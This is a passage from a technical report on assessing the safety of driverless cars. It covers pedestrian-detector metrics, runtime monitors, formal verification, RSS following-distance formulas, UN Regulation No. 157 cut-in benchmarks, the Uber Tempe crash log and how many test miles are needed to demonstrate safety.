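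The child's result is less worrying when broken down by distance. Nearly all the misses were at more than 80 metres, where the child covers only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, the detector and monitor together found the child in 99.4 percent of images. On the same assumptions as before, a car braking from 70 km/h needs about 41 metres, so it still has room to stop after missing the child beyond 80 metres.

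Adding the monitor raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, almost eighteenfold. Overall average precision fell just from 0.994 to 0.988, so a developer who watched only the average would barely have noticed the increase.

Average precision still appears in safety requirements. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply AMLAS to a stop-sign detector. They start with three sensible requirements: the detector must find a sign in 95 percent of images within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent of images, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. They then combine these into a single requirement for a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare. They acknowledge that one number is rarely enough and that the developer must show that meeting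 this threshold ensures all three original requirements are met.

SMIRK's results suggest that this would be hard to show. For pedestrians at the edge of the image, its average precision of 0.929 would pass the 0.90 limit, but it missed more than 15 percent of them, and the stop-sign requirement allows only 5 percent. It would be simpler to keep the three original requirements and test each one separately by distance, class and condition.

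### Weighting errors by their consequences

Some errors matter more than others, even within a group. Hawkins and colleagues point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign. One way to weight the late detection of a pedestrian is by the speed at which the car would hit them. The table assumes a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay.

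| Distance at first detection | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 23 m or more | No impact |
| 20 m | 22 km/h |
| 15 m | 35 km/h |
| 10 m | 45 km/h |

Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, one detector is late ten times, and each time it first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres. Another is late only five times but doesn't detect the pedestrian until 10 metres. If harm rises with the square of the impact speed, the second detector's late detections cause about twice as much harm in total.

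Like the required detection range, these weights depend on the planner. A weighted total is still an average, so it can hide poor results for one group. An assessor should also ask for a minimum result for each group.

### Weather and unfamiliar objects

Pavlitska and colleagues distinguish a network's lack of generalisation, which is failure on things unlike its training data, from its lack of robustness, which is sensitivity to changes in the input. They rate both as high risks in a threat analysis, but they based the ratings on judgement and didn't measure how often either failure occurs.

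Testers often measure robustness by adding artificial blur, rain or fog to clear images and increasing it in steps until the detector fails. This shows which conditions degrade detection most and roughly where the limit lies. To use the result in setting an ODD, testers must relate it to something measurable on the road, such as visibility in metres.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested the pedestrian detector YOLOv4 in a driving simulator. They required it to report a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images. In 100 runs in ordinary conditions, it was 99 percent reliable. In another 100 runs with combinations of rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, it failed 31 times. In one failure, the car turned a corner into low sun and the detector lost a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 images in a row.

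The researchers designed the difficult runs to expose weaknesses, so 31 percent isn't an estimate of the failure rate on real roads. YOLOv4 is an old general-purpose detector, and a robotaxi company's own network should do better. Still, if such difficult conditions made up 1 percent of driving, they would raise the overall failure rate only from 1 percent to 1.3 percent, and a developer who reported only that rate would hide almost all of the problem.

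Unfamiliar objects cause detectors both to miss pedestrians and to report ones that aren't there. SMIRK's detector recognised a child and a road worker without having trained on either, which is encouraging, though every figure walked upright through the same bare landscape. It also mistook some pyramids for pedestrians. The team had found earlier that the network couldn't tell people from simple shapes until the training data included images of a cylinder. Training on few objects other than people gives a network little basis for learning the difference. Real streets provide far more variety, but they will always contain something missing from the developer's data, such as a person in a carnival costume.

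People can also cause errors deliberately, by altering objects that the sensors detect or by tampering with the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend analysing such threats together with ordinary hazards, because the same weakness in a network often underlies both. ISO 21448 and SMIRK's safety case both exclude attacks, so an assessor should check that the developer has covered them in a separate security analysis.

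### How far formal verification reaches

Testing covers only the images that the testers have. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input within a defined range. Researchers most often try to prove local robustness. A network that classifies an image x as a pedestrian is locally robust at x if it gives the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by no more than a small number ε.

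An exact proof is difficult because a common type of artificial neuron passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, which gives up to 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons, though good solvers rule out most of them early. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid collisions. Researchers proved that a neural-network version gives consistent alerts throughout certain regions. But each of its networks has only five input numbers and about 300 neurons, while SMIRK's detector takes in more than a million numbers per image and has about 7.5 million weights.

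Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each neuron and pass these ranges from layer to layer. This scales better but loses information. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only the ranges will give a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers the ranges can grow so wide that the method can't prove that a robust network is robust. Yang and Wang wrote in 2025 that formal verification was still limited by the size of production networks and by the kinds of property it could express.

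Better tools may make it possible to verify larger networks, but the proofs would still leave much of the safety question unanswered. Hawkins and colleagues note that knowing a network tolerates a change of 0.06 in each pixel is little help in predicting how it will perform in rain, which can alter many pixels by much more. Researchers can sometimes prove robustness to a change that one number describes, such as a uniform drop in brightness, but the effects of rain, spray and dirt can't be described that simply.

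A proof of local robustness also applies to only one image at a time, so it doesn't cover the next pedestrian, or the same one a few steps further on. It doesn't establish that the original answer was right, either. If the network mistakes a woman in a grey coat for a wall, the proof shows that it will keep making this mistake under every small change to the image. To prove that a network detects all pedestrians, someone would first have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki found this same problem with the software rules of ISO 26262.

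AMLAS accepts formal verification, testing or both as evidence, and requires a justification for translating a safety requirement into a mathematical property. For a detector that works on camera images, most of the evidence will have to come from tests.

### Monitors in the running vehicle

Because tests can't cover everything, AMLAS also requires the vehicle to check for errors while it drives. The simplest signal is the detector's confidence. This has to be calibrated to be useful, so that about 80 percent of detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Developers can check calibration on test data, but a network that is well calibrated in sunshine may be overconfident in fog. They can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This takes more computing power and doesn't help when all the networks make the same mistake.

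An out-of-distribution monitor detects inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small fraction of its size and then rebuilds it. Because the network was trained on images of pedestrians, it should rebuild a pedestrian well and a traffic cone badly. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a set limit, SMIRK rejects the detection.

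On the verification data, the monitor rejected every simple shape that the detector had mistaken for a person. It also wrongly rejected 2,762 of 151,976 correct detections of people within 80 metres, or 1.8 percent, compared with 20 of 101,320, or 0.02 percent, on the internal test data. The road worker accounted for 2,546 of the wrong rejections on the verification data, probably because nobody in the training data was dressed like him. The internal test data included no road worker, so the test did not reveal this problem.

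SMIRK makes such errors worse because once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. One mistake can therefore cancel braking for the rest of the encounter. The monitor is also unreliable at close range, and the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. A driverless car should normally slow down for an unfamiliar object in the road, so that a wrong rejection would delay the car by a few seconds instead of possibly killing someone.

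Yang and Wang's monitor checks the detector's output, rather than the image, against explicit rules, such as their requirement for steady confidence within 30 metres. It raises an alarm if a tracked pedestrian suddenly vanishes from that output. They write each rule in a formal logic, and software turns it into a small program that uses less than 0.1 percent of the detector's processor time. This is a more practical use of formal methods than trying to verify the detector itself.

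The monitor caught 29 of the 31 failures in difficult conditions and raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs. Because these samples are small, the true miss rate could be as high as 21 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be up to 3.6 percent per run. At that rate, a taxi that met ten such situations an hour would have a false alarm about every three hours, and might make a needless emergency stop each time.

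In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The output was steady and broke none of the monitor's rules. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the detector must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. Testers can check this on recordings for which they know the right answer, but a car on the road doesn't have that answer. This kind of monitor also can't flag a pedestrian's disappearance if the detector never found the pedestrian. To catch either error, the vehicle needs information from outside the network, such as a lidar check for solid objects.

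## Assessing the algorithms that decide how to drive

A car that detects every pedestrian can still hit one if its planner chooses the wrong speed or brakes too late. The planner is also harder to test than perception. A tester can run a pedestrian detector on recorded images, because the images stay the same whatever the detector reports. But when a planner changes lanes, nearby drivers react, and a recording made without that lane change can't show how.

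### Rules written as formulas

If developers write the planner's safety rules as formulas, an assessor can check the mathematics and then test whether the car follows the rules. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the supplier Mobileye, proposed the best-known set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS formalizes the legal idea that drivers owe others reasonable care. Under RSS, a car should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where it can't see far, and it should avoid any accident it can without causing another.

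For one car following another, the smallest safe distance is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that, it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

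Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates during the response time, covering 10.25 metres and reaching 21 metres per second. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one value and leaves the rest alone.

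| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 40 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 57 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65 m |

The last row is the most cautious, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what every driver may assume about others.

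### What the formula guarantees

When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the car to go on accelerating at up to *a* for the response time, then requires it to brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that starts from a safe gap and obeys this rule never hits the car in front. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the formula has left just enough room to brake, so the car either gets back to a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

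*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule and a version for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both have to brake. With the values above, the cars would need about 131 metres between them if both braked at 4 metres per second squared.

The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse, and if the rear car can brake at b, which it may not be able to do on ice. Even when these conditions hold, the car can still be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the car doesn't cause an accident.

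The formula also depends on perception reporting the right distances and speeds. If the rear car in the example overestimates the gap by 10 percent, it will keep a true distance of 36.7 metres when it measures 40.4. If the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car will hit it at about 20 km/h despite following the rule. Oboril and colleagues relied on this kind of proof when they assumed, in their motorway study, that a formal model prevents planning errors. That assumption is reasonable as long as the perception budget covers errors in distance and speed as well as missed objects.

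An assessor can check a drive against RSS without knowing how the planner works inside. With an accurate record of the drive, the assessor can calculate the safe distance at each moment and look for cases where the gap was too small and the car didn't respond. This requires reference measurements of the other vehicles, since the car's own perception log would contain any errors its perception system made.

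### Writing down the assumptions

Two developers can use the same formula and get different distances because one expects other drivers to brake harder. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022 to make such assumptions explicit (IEEE, 2022). For a set of scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that a developer must consider when building a safety model such as RSS. It also describes ways to check that a model has taken them into account. IEEE approved an amendment in 2025.

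The standard covers the kinds of assumption, but the developer still has to justify the numbers. Following distance depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. In the example, assuming 6 metres per second squared gives a distance of 32 metres, and assuming 8 gives 40. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, offers methods for finding and validating such values (IEEE (2024)). An assessor should ask what data support the chosen figure and how often real drivers brake harder than that.

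The standard's IEEE working group says that it doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer who cites it has therefore shown that the planner's assumptions about how other road users will behave are explicit, which is useful but limited evidence of safety.

Shinde and colleagues propose the reverse check, on what other people can expect from the automated vehicle. They call this predictability, and it matters because pedestrians and drivers mostly judge what a car will do from how it moves. A robotaxi that slows for a crosswalk, speeds up and then slows again may never break an RSS rule, but the pedestrian won't know whether to cross. Assessors would compare the car's motion with what a given kind of observer could reasonably expect, without requiring it to drive like an average person. They would also show people recordings of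 the car to see whether they can tell what it will do next.

### Human drivers as a yardstick

The formulas don't specify which crashes a planner should avoid. For motorways, UN Regulation No. 157, on Level 3 lane keeping, sets this standard by comparing the system with a competent and careful human driver. Its hardest case is the cut-in, in which a slower car suddenly moves into the lane ahead of the automated vehicle.

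Under the regulation's fixed requirement for cut-ins, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is equivalent to responding after 0.35 seconds and then braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the system is travelling 10 metres per second faster than the other car, it must avoid any collision more than 1.18 seconds away, a gap of 11.8 metres. UNECE specifies that the time is measured from when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The requirement applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point.

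For a wider range of situations, an annex offers two computer models of a driver. Both can only brake, not steer.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to respond | When the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | When its estimate of the risk rises above zero |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s², if a collision is less than 2 s away | Up to 4 m/s² for a mild risk and 6 m/s² for a critical one |

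To judge a cut-in, the assessor simulates it with the model in place of the ADS. If the model avoids the collision, the cut-in counts as preventable and the ADS must avoid it too. If the model crashes, the cut-in counts as unpreventable, though UNECE expects an ADS to avoid some of these as well.

Suppose the ADS is doing 100 km/h when a car travelling 36 km/h slower swerves into its lane. The gap closes by 10 metres every second. Model 1 starts braking after 1.15 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by 11.5 metres, and needs about another 9.5 metres to slow to the other car's speed. If the gap was 25 metres when the other car began to leave its lane, the collision was preventable. If it was 15 metres, the model crashes, so the ADS is allowed to crash too.

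The assessment is only as reliable as the model behind it, and the two models differ a lot. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both on 38 real cut-ins from a study that had filmed more than 3,000 American volunteers as they drove. In each cut-in, the driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash. The researchers reconstructed the events and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

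Model 1 generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 events. An authority using it would have excused an ADS for three crashes that ordinary people avoided. Model 2 generally braked much earlier than the drivers, perhaps because it overreacts to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model isn't competent enough and the second is too careful.

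The sample is biased in favour of the human drivers, because by definition nobody collides in a near-crash. It also excludes distracted drivers and those who steered away. The experiment can therefore show that Model 1 is too slow in some cases, but not how often careful drivers crash in situations like these. It is still better evidence than the only earlier assessment that the researchers found, which used ordinary motorway traffic recorded by drone.

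The regulation states only that "guidance can be taken" from the two models, so a manufacturer could choose the more lenient one. An assessor should ask for results from both and look closely at the cut-ins where they disagree. The classification may soon matter more. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Britain proposed in May 2026 to state explicitly that the system must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions.

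### Tempe and the join between perception and planning

A planner can follow sensible rules and still fail because of the input it gets from the perception system. The log the NTSB published from the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe shows how this happened within six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Elaine Herzberg | Path the system predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
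| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its earlier positions. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 2 metres sideways between the first and third rows of the table, which is enough to show that she is crossing the road. But the software ignored that movement when it relabelled her, and it treated an unknown object as stationary.

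RSS alone would not have solved this problem, because none of its formulas requires a planner to brake when it receives "stationary object, not in our lane."

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner planned a path around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car sounded no alert until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Only then did the car begin to slow, and it did so gently.

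Besides delaying braking by one second, Uber let deceleration increase at no more than 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph under this limit, but to about 23 mph under the 20 m/s³ limit Uber adopted later, so an assessor who asked only about the one-second delay would have missed most of the problem.

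After the crash, Uber removed the pause and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. According to the company, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to avoid hitting her. The simulation shows that the engineers fixed a failure they already knew about, but not that they would have found other failures in advance.

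Testing perception and the planner separately could easily have missed the fault, because the sensors would have passed a detection test and the planner would have done well with stable labels. To find the fault, a tester has to give the planner realistic perception output, for example by replaying a recorded crossing and switching the pedestrian's label every half-second. The predicted path should barely change.

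A hazard analysis could have revealed the delay before any test. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, looks for commands that could be unsafe in some situation. Analysts applying it to a planner would ask what happens if braking comes a second late. UN Regulation No. 157 lists System-Theoretic Process Analysis among the methods a manufacturer may use.

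### When the planner is a network

Many developers now train the planner on examples. In imitation learning, a network learns from recorded traffic to reproduce the path that a human driver took. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions in a simulator and learns from a score. Neither method produces a formula for following distance that an assessor could read and check.

If perception is still separate from planning, the assessor can at least control what the planner receives. The assessor can give it a list of objects with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, move her closer in half-metre steps and record whether the car brakes at each distance. Thousands of such tests take little time because nobody has to produce images. A gap in the results, such as braking at 24 and 23 metres but not at 23.5, would show that the network has learned something strange.

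An end-to-end network goes from sensor data to a driving path or to steering and braking commands, with no list of objects in between. Its supporters argue, with good reason, that such a list discards useful information. In the Tempe crash, the list from Uber's perception system gave a label and a position for a woman pushing a bicycle, and lost nearly everything else about her. A single network could use her posture and movement directly, without first having to choose between "bicycle" and "unknown object".

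But losing the list also removes several kinds of evidence. The developer can no longer measure how often the system misses pedestrians in low sun, only how often the car fails to slow for them. If one network blends all the sensors, the developer also can't measure each sensor's misses separately, as BMW's engineers did. After a crash, investigators will find it hard to tell a perception error from a planning error, a problem Japan has raised at the UN. Retraining to fix one fault may also change the car's behaviour in any other situation, so earlier results lose much of their value.

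UN Regulation No. 157 shows that existing rules rely partly on the division between perception and decision-making. It requires the manufacturer to provide a diagram that includes perception and object detection and describes the decision-making. An accurate diagram of an end-to-end system might show all of these as a single box. The regulation's performance requirements don't depend on the division. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must not hit an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, and a tester can check this on a track without knowing anything about the software.

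### Getting some of the evidence back

One remedy is to make the network output intermediate results, such as boxes around pedestrians or predicted paths, as well as driving commands. Testers can then evaluate these results as they would those of an ordinary detector. The value of these tests depends on whether the network uses the intermediate results to drive. If a side branch produces the boxes, the network may mark a pedestrian correctly while the part that controls the brakes does not respond to her.

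An assessor can compare failures to test whether the network's bounding boxes are a useful guide to what the car will do. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the boxes miss ten pedestrians and the car fails to slow for twelve. If both failures occur together in nine encounters, the boxes are a useful guide, but if they occur together in only one, a good score for the boxes is weak evidence of good driving. A more direct test is to remove the pedestrian from the network's internal data and see whether the planned path changes.

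The second remedy is an independent checker that examines each planned path before the car follows it. The checker can be conventional software that applies rules such as RSS, and it can order the car to brake if the path breaks one. However complicated the network is, the assessor can then concentrate on the checker, which is a much smaller program and can override the network's plan.

The weakness is again perception. The checker needs its own information about where everything is, and it can't reject a path through a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Suppose the network plans a dangerous path in one encounter in 10,000, and the checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the network's failures involve people neither system can detect, the figure rises to about 11 in a million. The checker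 should therefore use different sensors from the network, or at least different software and training data.

False alarms matter too. With ten encounters an hour, a checker that wrongly rejects one safe path in 1,000 will cause a needless stop about every 100 hours. Uber introduced its fatal delay to avoid such stops, so an assessor should find out what the developer has done to make the checker less sensitive.

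Developers have begun to combine these two remedies. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that its driving model, although trained end to end, also produces explicit objects and road features, and that an onboard layer validates the paths it generates. In January 2026 Nvidia described an end-to-end network for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 car, with a conventional software stack running beside it as a safeguard. These descriptions don't show how well the safeguards work. For a safety case, the developer would need to report how often the checker lets a dangerous path through and how often it blocks a safe one.

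The third remedy is closed-loop testing, in which the system's actions determine what it encounters next. Many published comparisons of learned planners are open-loop. They show the network a recorded scene, compare its proposed path with the human driver's, and move on to the next scene regardless of what the network proposed.

Open-loop testing hides errors that build up. Suppose a network steers half a degree to the left of the correct direction at 72 km/h. After one second its path is only about 17 centimetres off, which looks like an excellent score, and the next scene puts the car back in the middle of the lane. A closed-loop test doesn't reset the car, so if the error persists, the car is almost 90 centimetres off after five seconds and may be over the lane marking. The network also has to cope with a view it may never have seen in training, because the human drivers it learned from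 rarely drifted that far.

An open-loop score can also penalise good driving. If the human driver passed a cyclist on the left and the network would have waited behind, the network scores poorly for a safe choice. An assessor should therefore give open-loop results little weight in deployment decisions.

Closed-loop tests need other road users who respond to the vehicle being tested. In the cut-in study by Olleja and colleagues, the other car repeated its recorded movements. That is acceptable for a few seconds of braking but not for a merge, where each driver watches the other. For an end-to-end network, the simulator must also generate realistic camera, radar and lidar data at every step, so each simulated encounter takes more work to produce than a labelled image.

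## How much road testing and simulation is enough

A closed-loop test shows how a car handles one encounter. To decide whether the car is safe enough to deploy, an assessor needs to know how often it fails across all the encounters it will have. Fatal crashes are so rare that no developer can drive far enough on public roads before deployment to measure their rate by counting them.

### What failure-free miles can prove

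Suppose a car has a probability r per mile of being involved in a death. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−rn). If this chance is 5 percent and the car completes the n miles without a death, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below r. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives n = (ln 20)/r, or about 3/r.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of automated vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

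The latest full-year rate is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10, which gives a requirement of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which would raise the requirement to 294 million. But the rate for the first half of 2025 was also below that year's average, so the full-year rate is the better benchmark.

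The benchmark should also match the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). In 2025 the fatality rate per 100 million vehicle miles was 0.57 in Massachusetts and 1.50 in Arizona, so the same test would take about 526 million miles in Massachusetts and 200 million in Arizona.

A car twice as safe as the average would have only a 22 percent chance of passing this test by completing 272 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74 percent chance. If the test plan allows one death, the distance rises to about 4.74/r, or 431 million miles. If it allows two, the distance is 6.30/r, or 572 million miles. The developer has to choose the number of deaths allowed in advance, because a company that keeps extending the test until it passes has less than 95 percent confidence in the result.

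Estimating the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate the rate within 20 percent, and would be involved in about 96 deaths over that distance. A fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

Injuries are common enough for road tests to measure their rate. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the requirement falls to about 4 million injury-free miles, which 100 cars could cover in a little over two months. However, a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car that never hits anyone in town could still fail to recognise an overturned truck on the motorway.

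All of these figures assume that the car stays the same. If a developer changes the software every month, 100 cars will drive about 1.8 million miles with each version, less than 1 percent of what the test requires. Strictly, the count restarts with each new version. Few engineers would discard all the earlier evidence after a small change, but keeping it requires justifying the assumption that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

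### Starting from what is already known

The 3/r rule ignores everything an assessor knows before the test begins. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, one of the researchers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. It is better to ask how much the driving adds to the assessor's existing confidence. The researcher warns that strong claims are still hard to prove because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

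Salako and Muhammad use this approach in their August 2026 study of a monitor that either allows the planner's proposed action or intervenes. The assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the monitor makes no more than 1.09 errors per 10 billion decisions, and wants to become 95 percent confident that its error rate is below some looser limit. Many sets of prior beliefs fit that starting point, and the researchers use the one that gives the lowest final confidence. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference.

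If the looser limit is ten times the original target, the formula requires about 760 million decisions without an error, compared with 2.75 billion under the 3/r rule. An assessor who started out only 50 percent confident would need about 3 billion, so the earlier evidence would not reduce the number required.

Salako and Muhammad mainly study the "fidelity" of operational data, meaning how much detail the records contain. A monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and some logs record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails. If the first error comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor using the coarse log regains confidence after roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one using a log that gives the type of error needs about 10 trillion.

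The difference arises because a monitor can have a very low overall error rate and still make one type of error far more often than the other. The study assumes only that neither type is rarer than one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) decisions. A sceptical assessor could therefore believe that a good monitor almost never misses a danger and that nearly all its errors are false alarms. For that assessor, a single miss is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor *never* makes one of the two errors, no number of later successes will restore the confidence lost when that error occurs.

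Salako and Muhammad's results are mathematical and use illustrative numbers, not data from a real fleet. The results also describe what the most sceptical assessor would need, so most people would need less evidence. The practical advice to record the type of every failure is still sound and fairly easy to carry out, though it takes some work because someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor hadn't stopped the car.

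The study also examines what happens if successive decisions aren't independent. In the worst case, confidence rises at first and then falls as the failure-free run gets longer, because a very long run may only mean that conditions stayed easy. For example, a million failure-free miles in dry weather are not good evidence that a vehicle can handle a storm.

### Redundancy and shared causes

As in BMW's pedestrian example, testing subsystems separately can take far less time than testing the whole car. Suppose a car has two sensor subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the car is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, this happens once in 100 million hours. Testers could support that rate with about 30,000 failure-free hours for each subsystem, instead of 300 million for the complete car. But if 1 percent of the failures share a cause, both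 subsystems fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a general formula for the chance that two redundant subsystems fail together. If each fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail with a probability of about ρp + p². For example, if p is one in 10,000 and ρ is 0.01, then ρp is one in a million and p² is one in 100 million, so shared causes account for nearly all the risk of both failing.

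The researchers also calculated how many labelled images it would take to test a camera's neural network against the German rate of fatal accidents. Their most favourable assumptions include one test image for every 10 metres driven and a target ten times better than human drivers. Even then, a direct test would need 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Using two independent networks would reduce the number to about 52 million images, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

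In the RSS paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye aim for at most one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. They propose three redundant subsystems that use different technologies and decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. They assume that any two subsystems make the same type of mistake together at most c times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a dangerous miss and at most p of a dangerous false alarm, the probability that the majority makes either mistake is at most 6cp². When c is close to 1, testers need on the order of 100,000 examples for each subsystem instead of a billion for the whole system.

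The value of c, which is 1 if the subsystems make mistakes independently, is hard to determine. With c = 1, the target is met if each subsystem makes each type of mistake no more than about 1.3 times in 100,000 hours. If 1 percent of those mistakes have a shared cause, c is almost 800 and the bound rises from one in a billion to about eight in 10 million. Making each subsystem more reliable increases c unless the shared causes also become rarer.

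Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use physics to justify assuming a small c. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but they argue that it causes different mistakes, making a camera miss objects and a lidar report false ones. They also expect the lidar to make the car drive slowly in fog, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

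The argument about cameras and radar is persuasive, but the one about lidar isn't. Fog also weakens the lidar's echo, as the earlier range calculation showed, so the camera and lidar can both miss the same pedestrian. Dark clothing can have the same effect, because it reflects little light to a camera at night and little of a lidar's pulse at any time, as the black panel did in the Swiss tests.

Measuring the overlap takes as long as testing the whole car. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of the camera subsystem's failures are shared, a tester would need to observe about 300 of its failures, with the other subsystem working every time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours. A tester who drove the complete car for 3 million hours without a joint failure would have learned the same thing. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude more generally that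 proving the correlation is low enough to give the full saving requires about as much data as the direct test.

Their experiments suggest that independence is also hard to achieve. They trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. When both networks learned from the same data, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training data reduced this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while a different network design made almost no difference. Special training could bring the correlation down to about zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Using views of an object from different directions, a crude stand-in for different sensors, helped more but not enough. The researchers note that results from these toy problems don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Even with separate training data, though, the correlation was more than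 50 times the 0.01 that already removes most of the saving.

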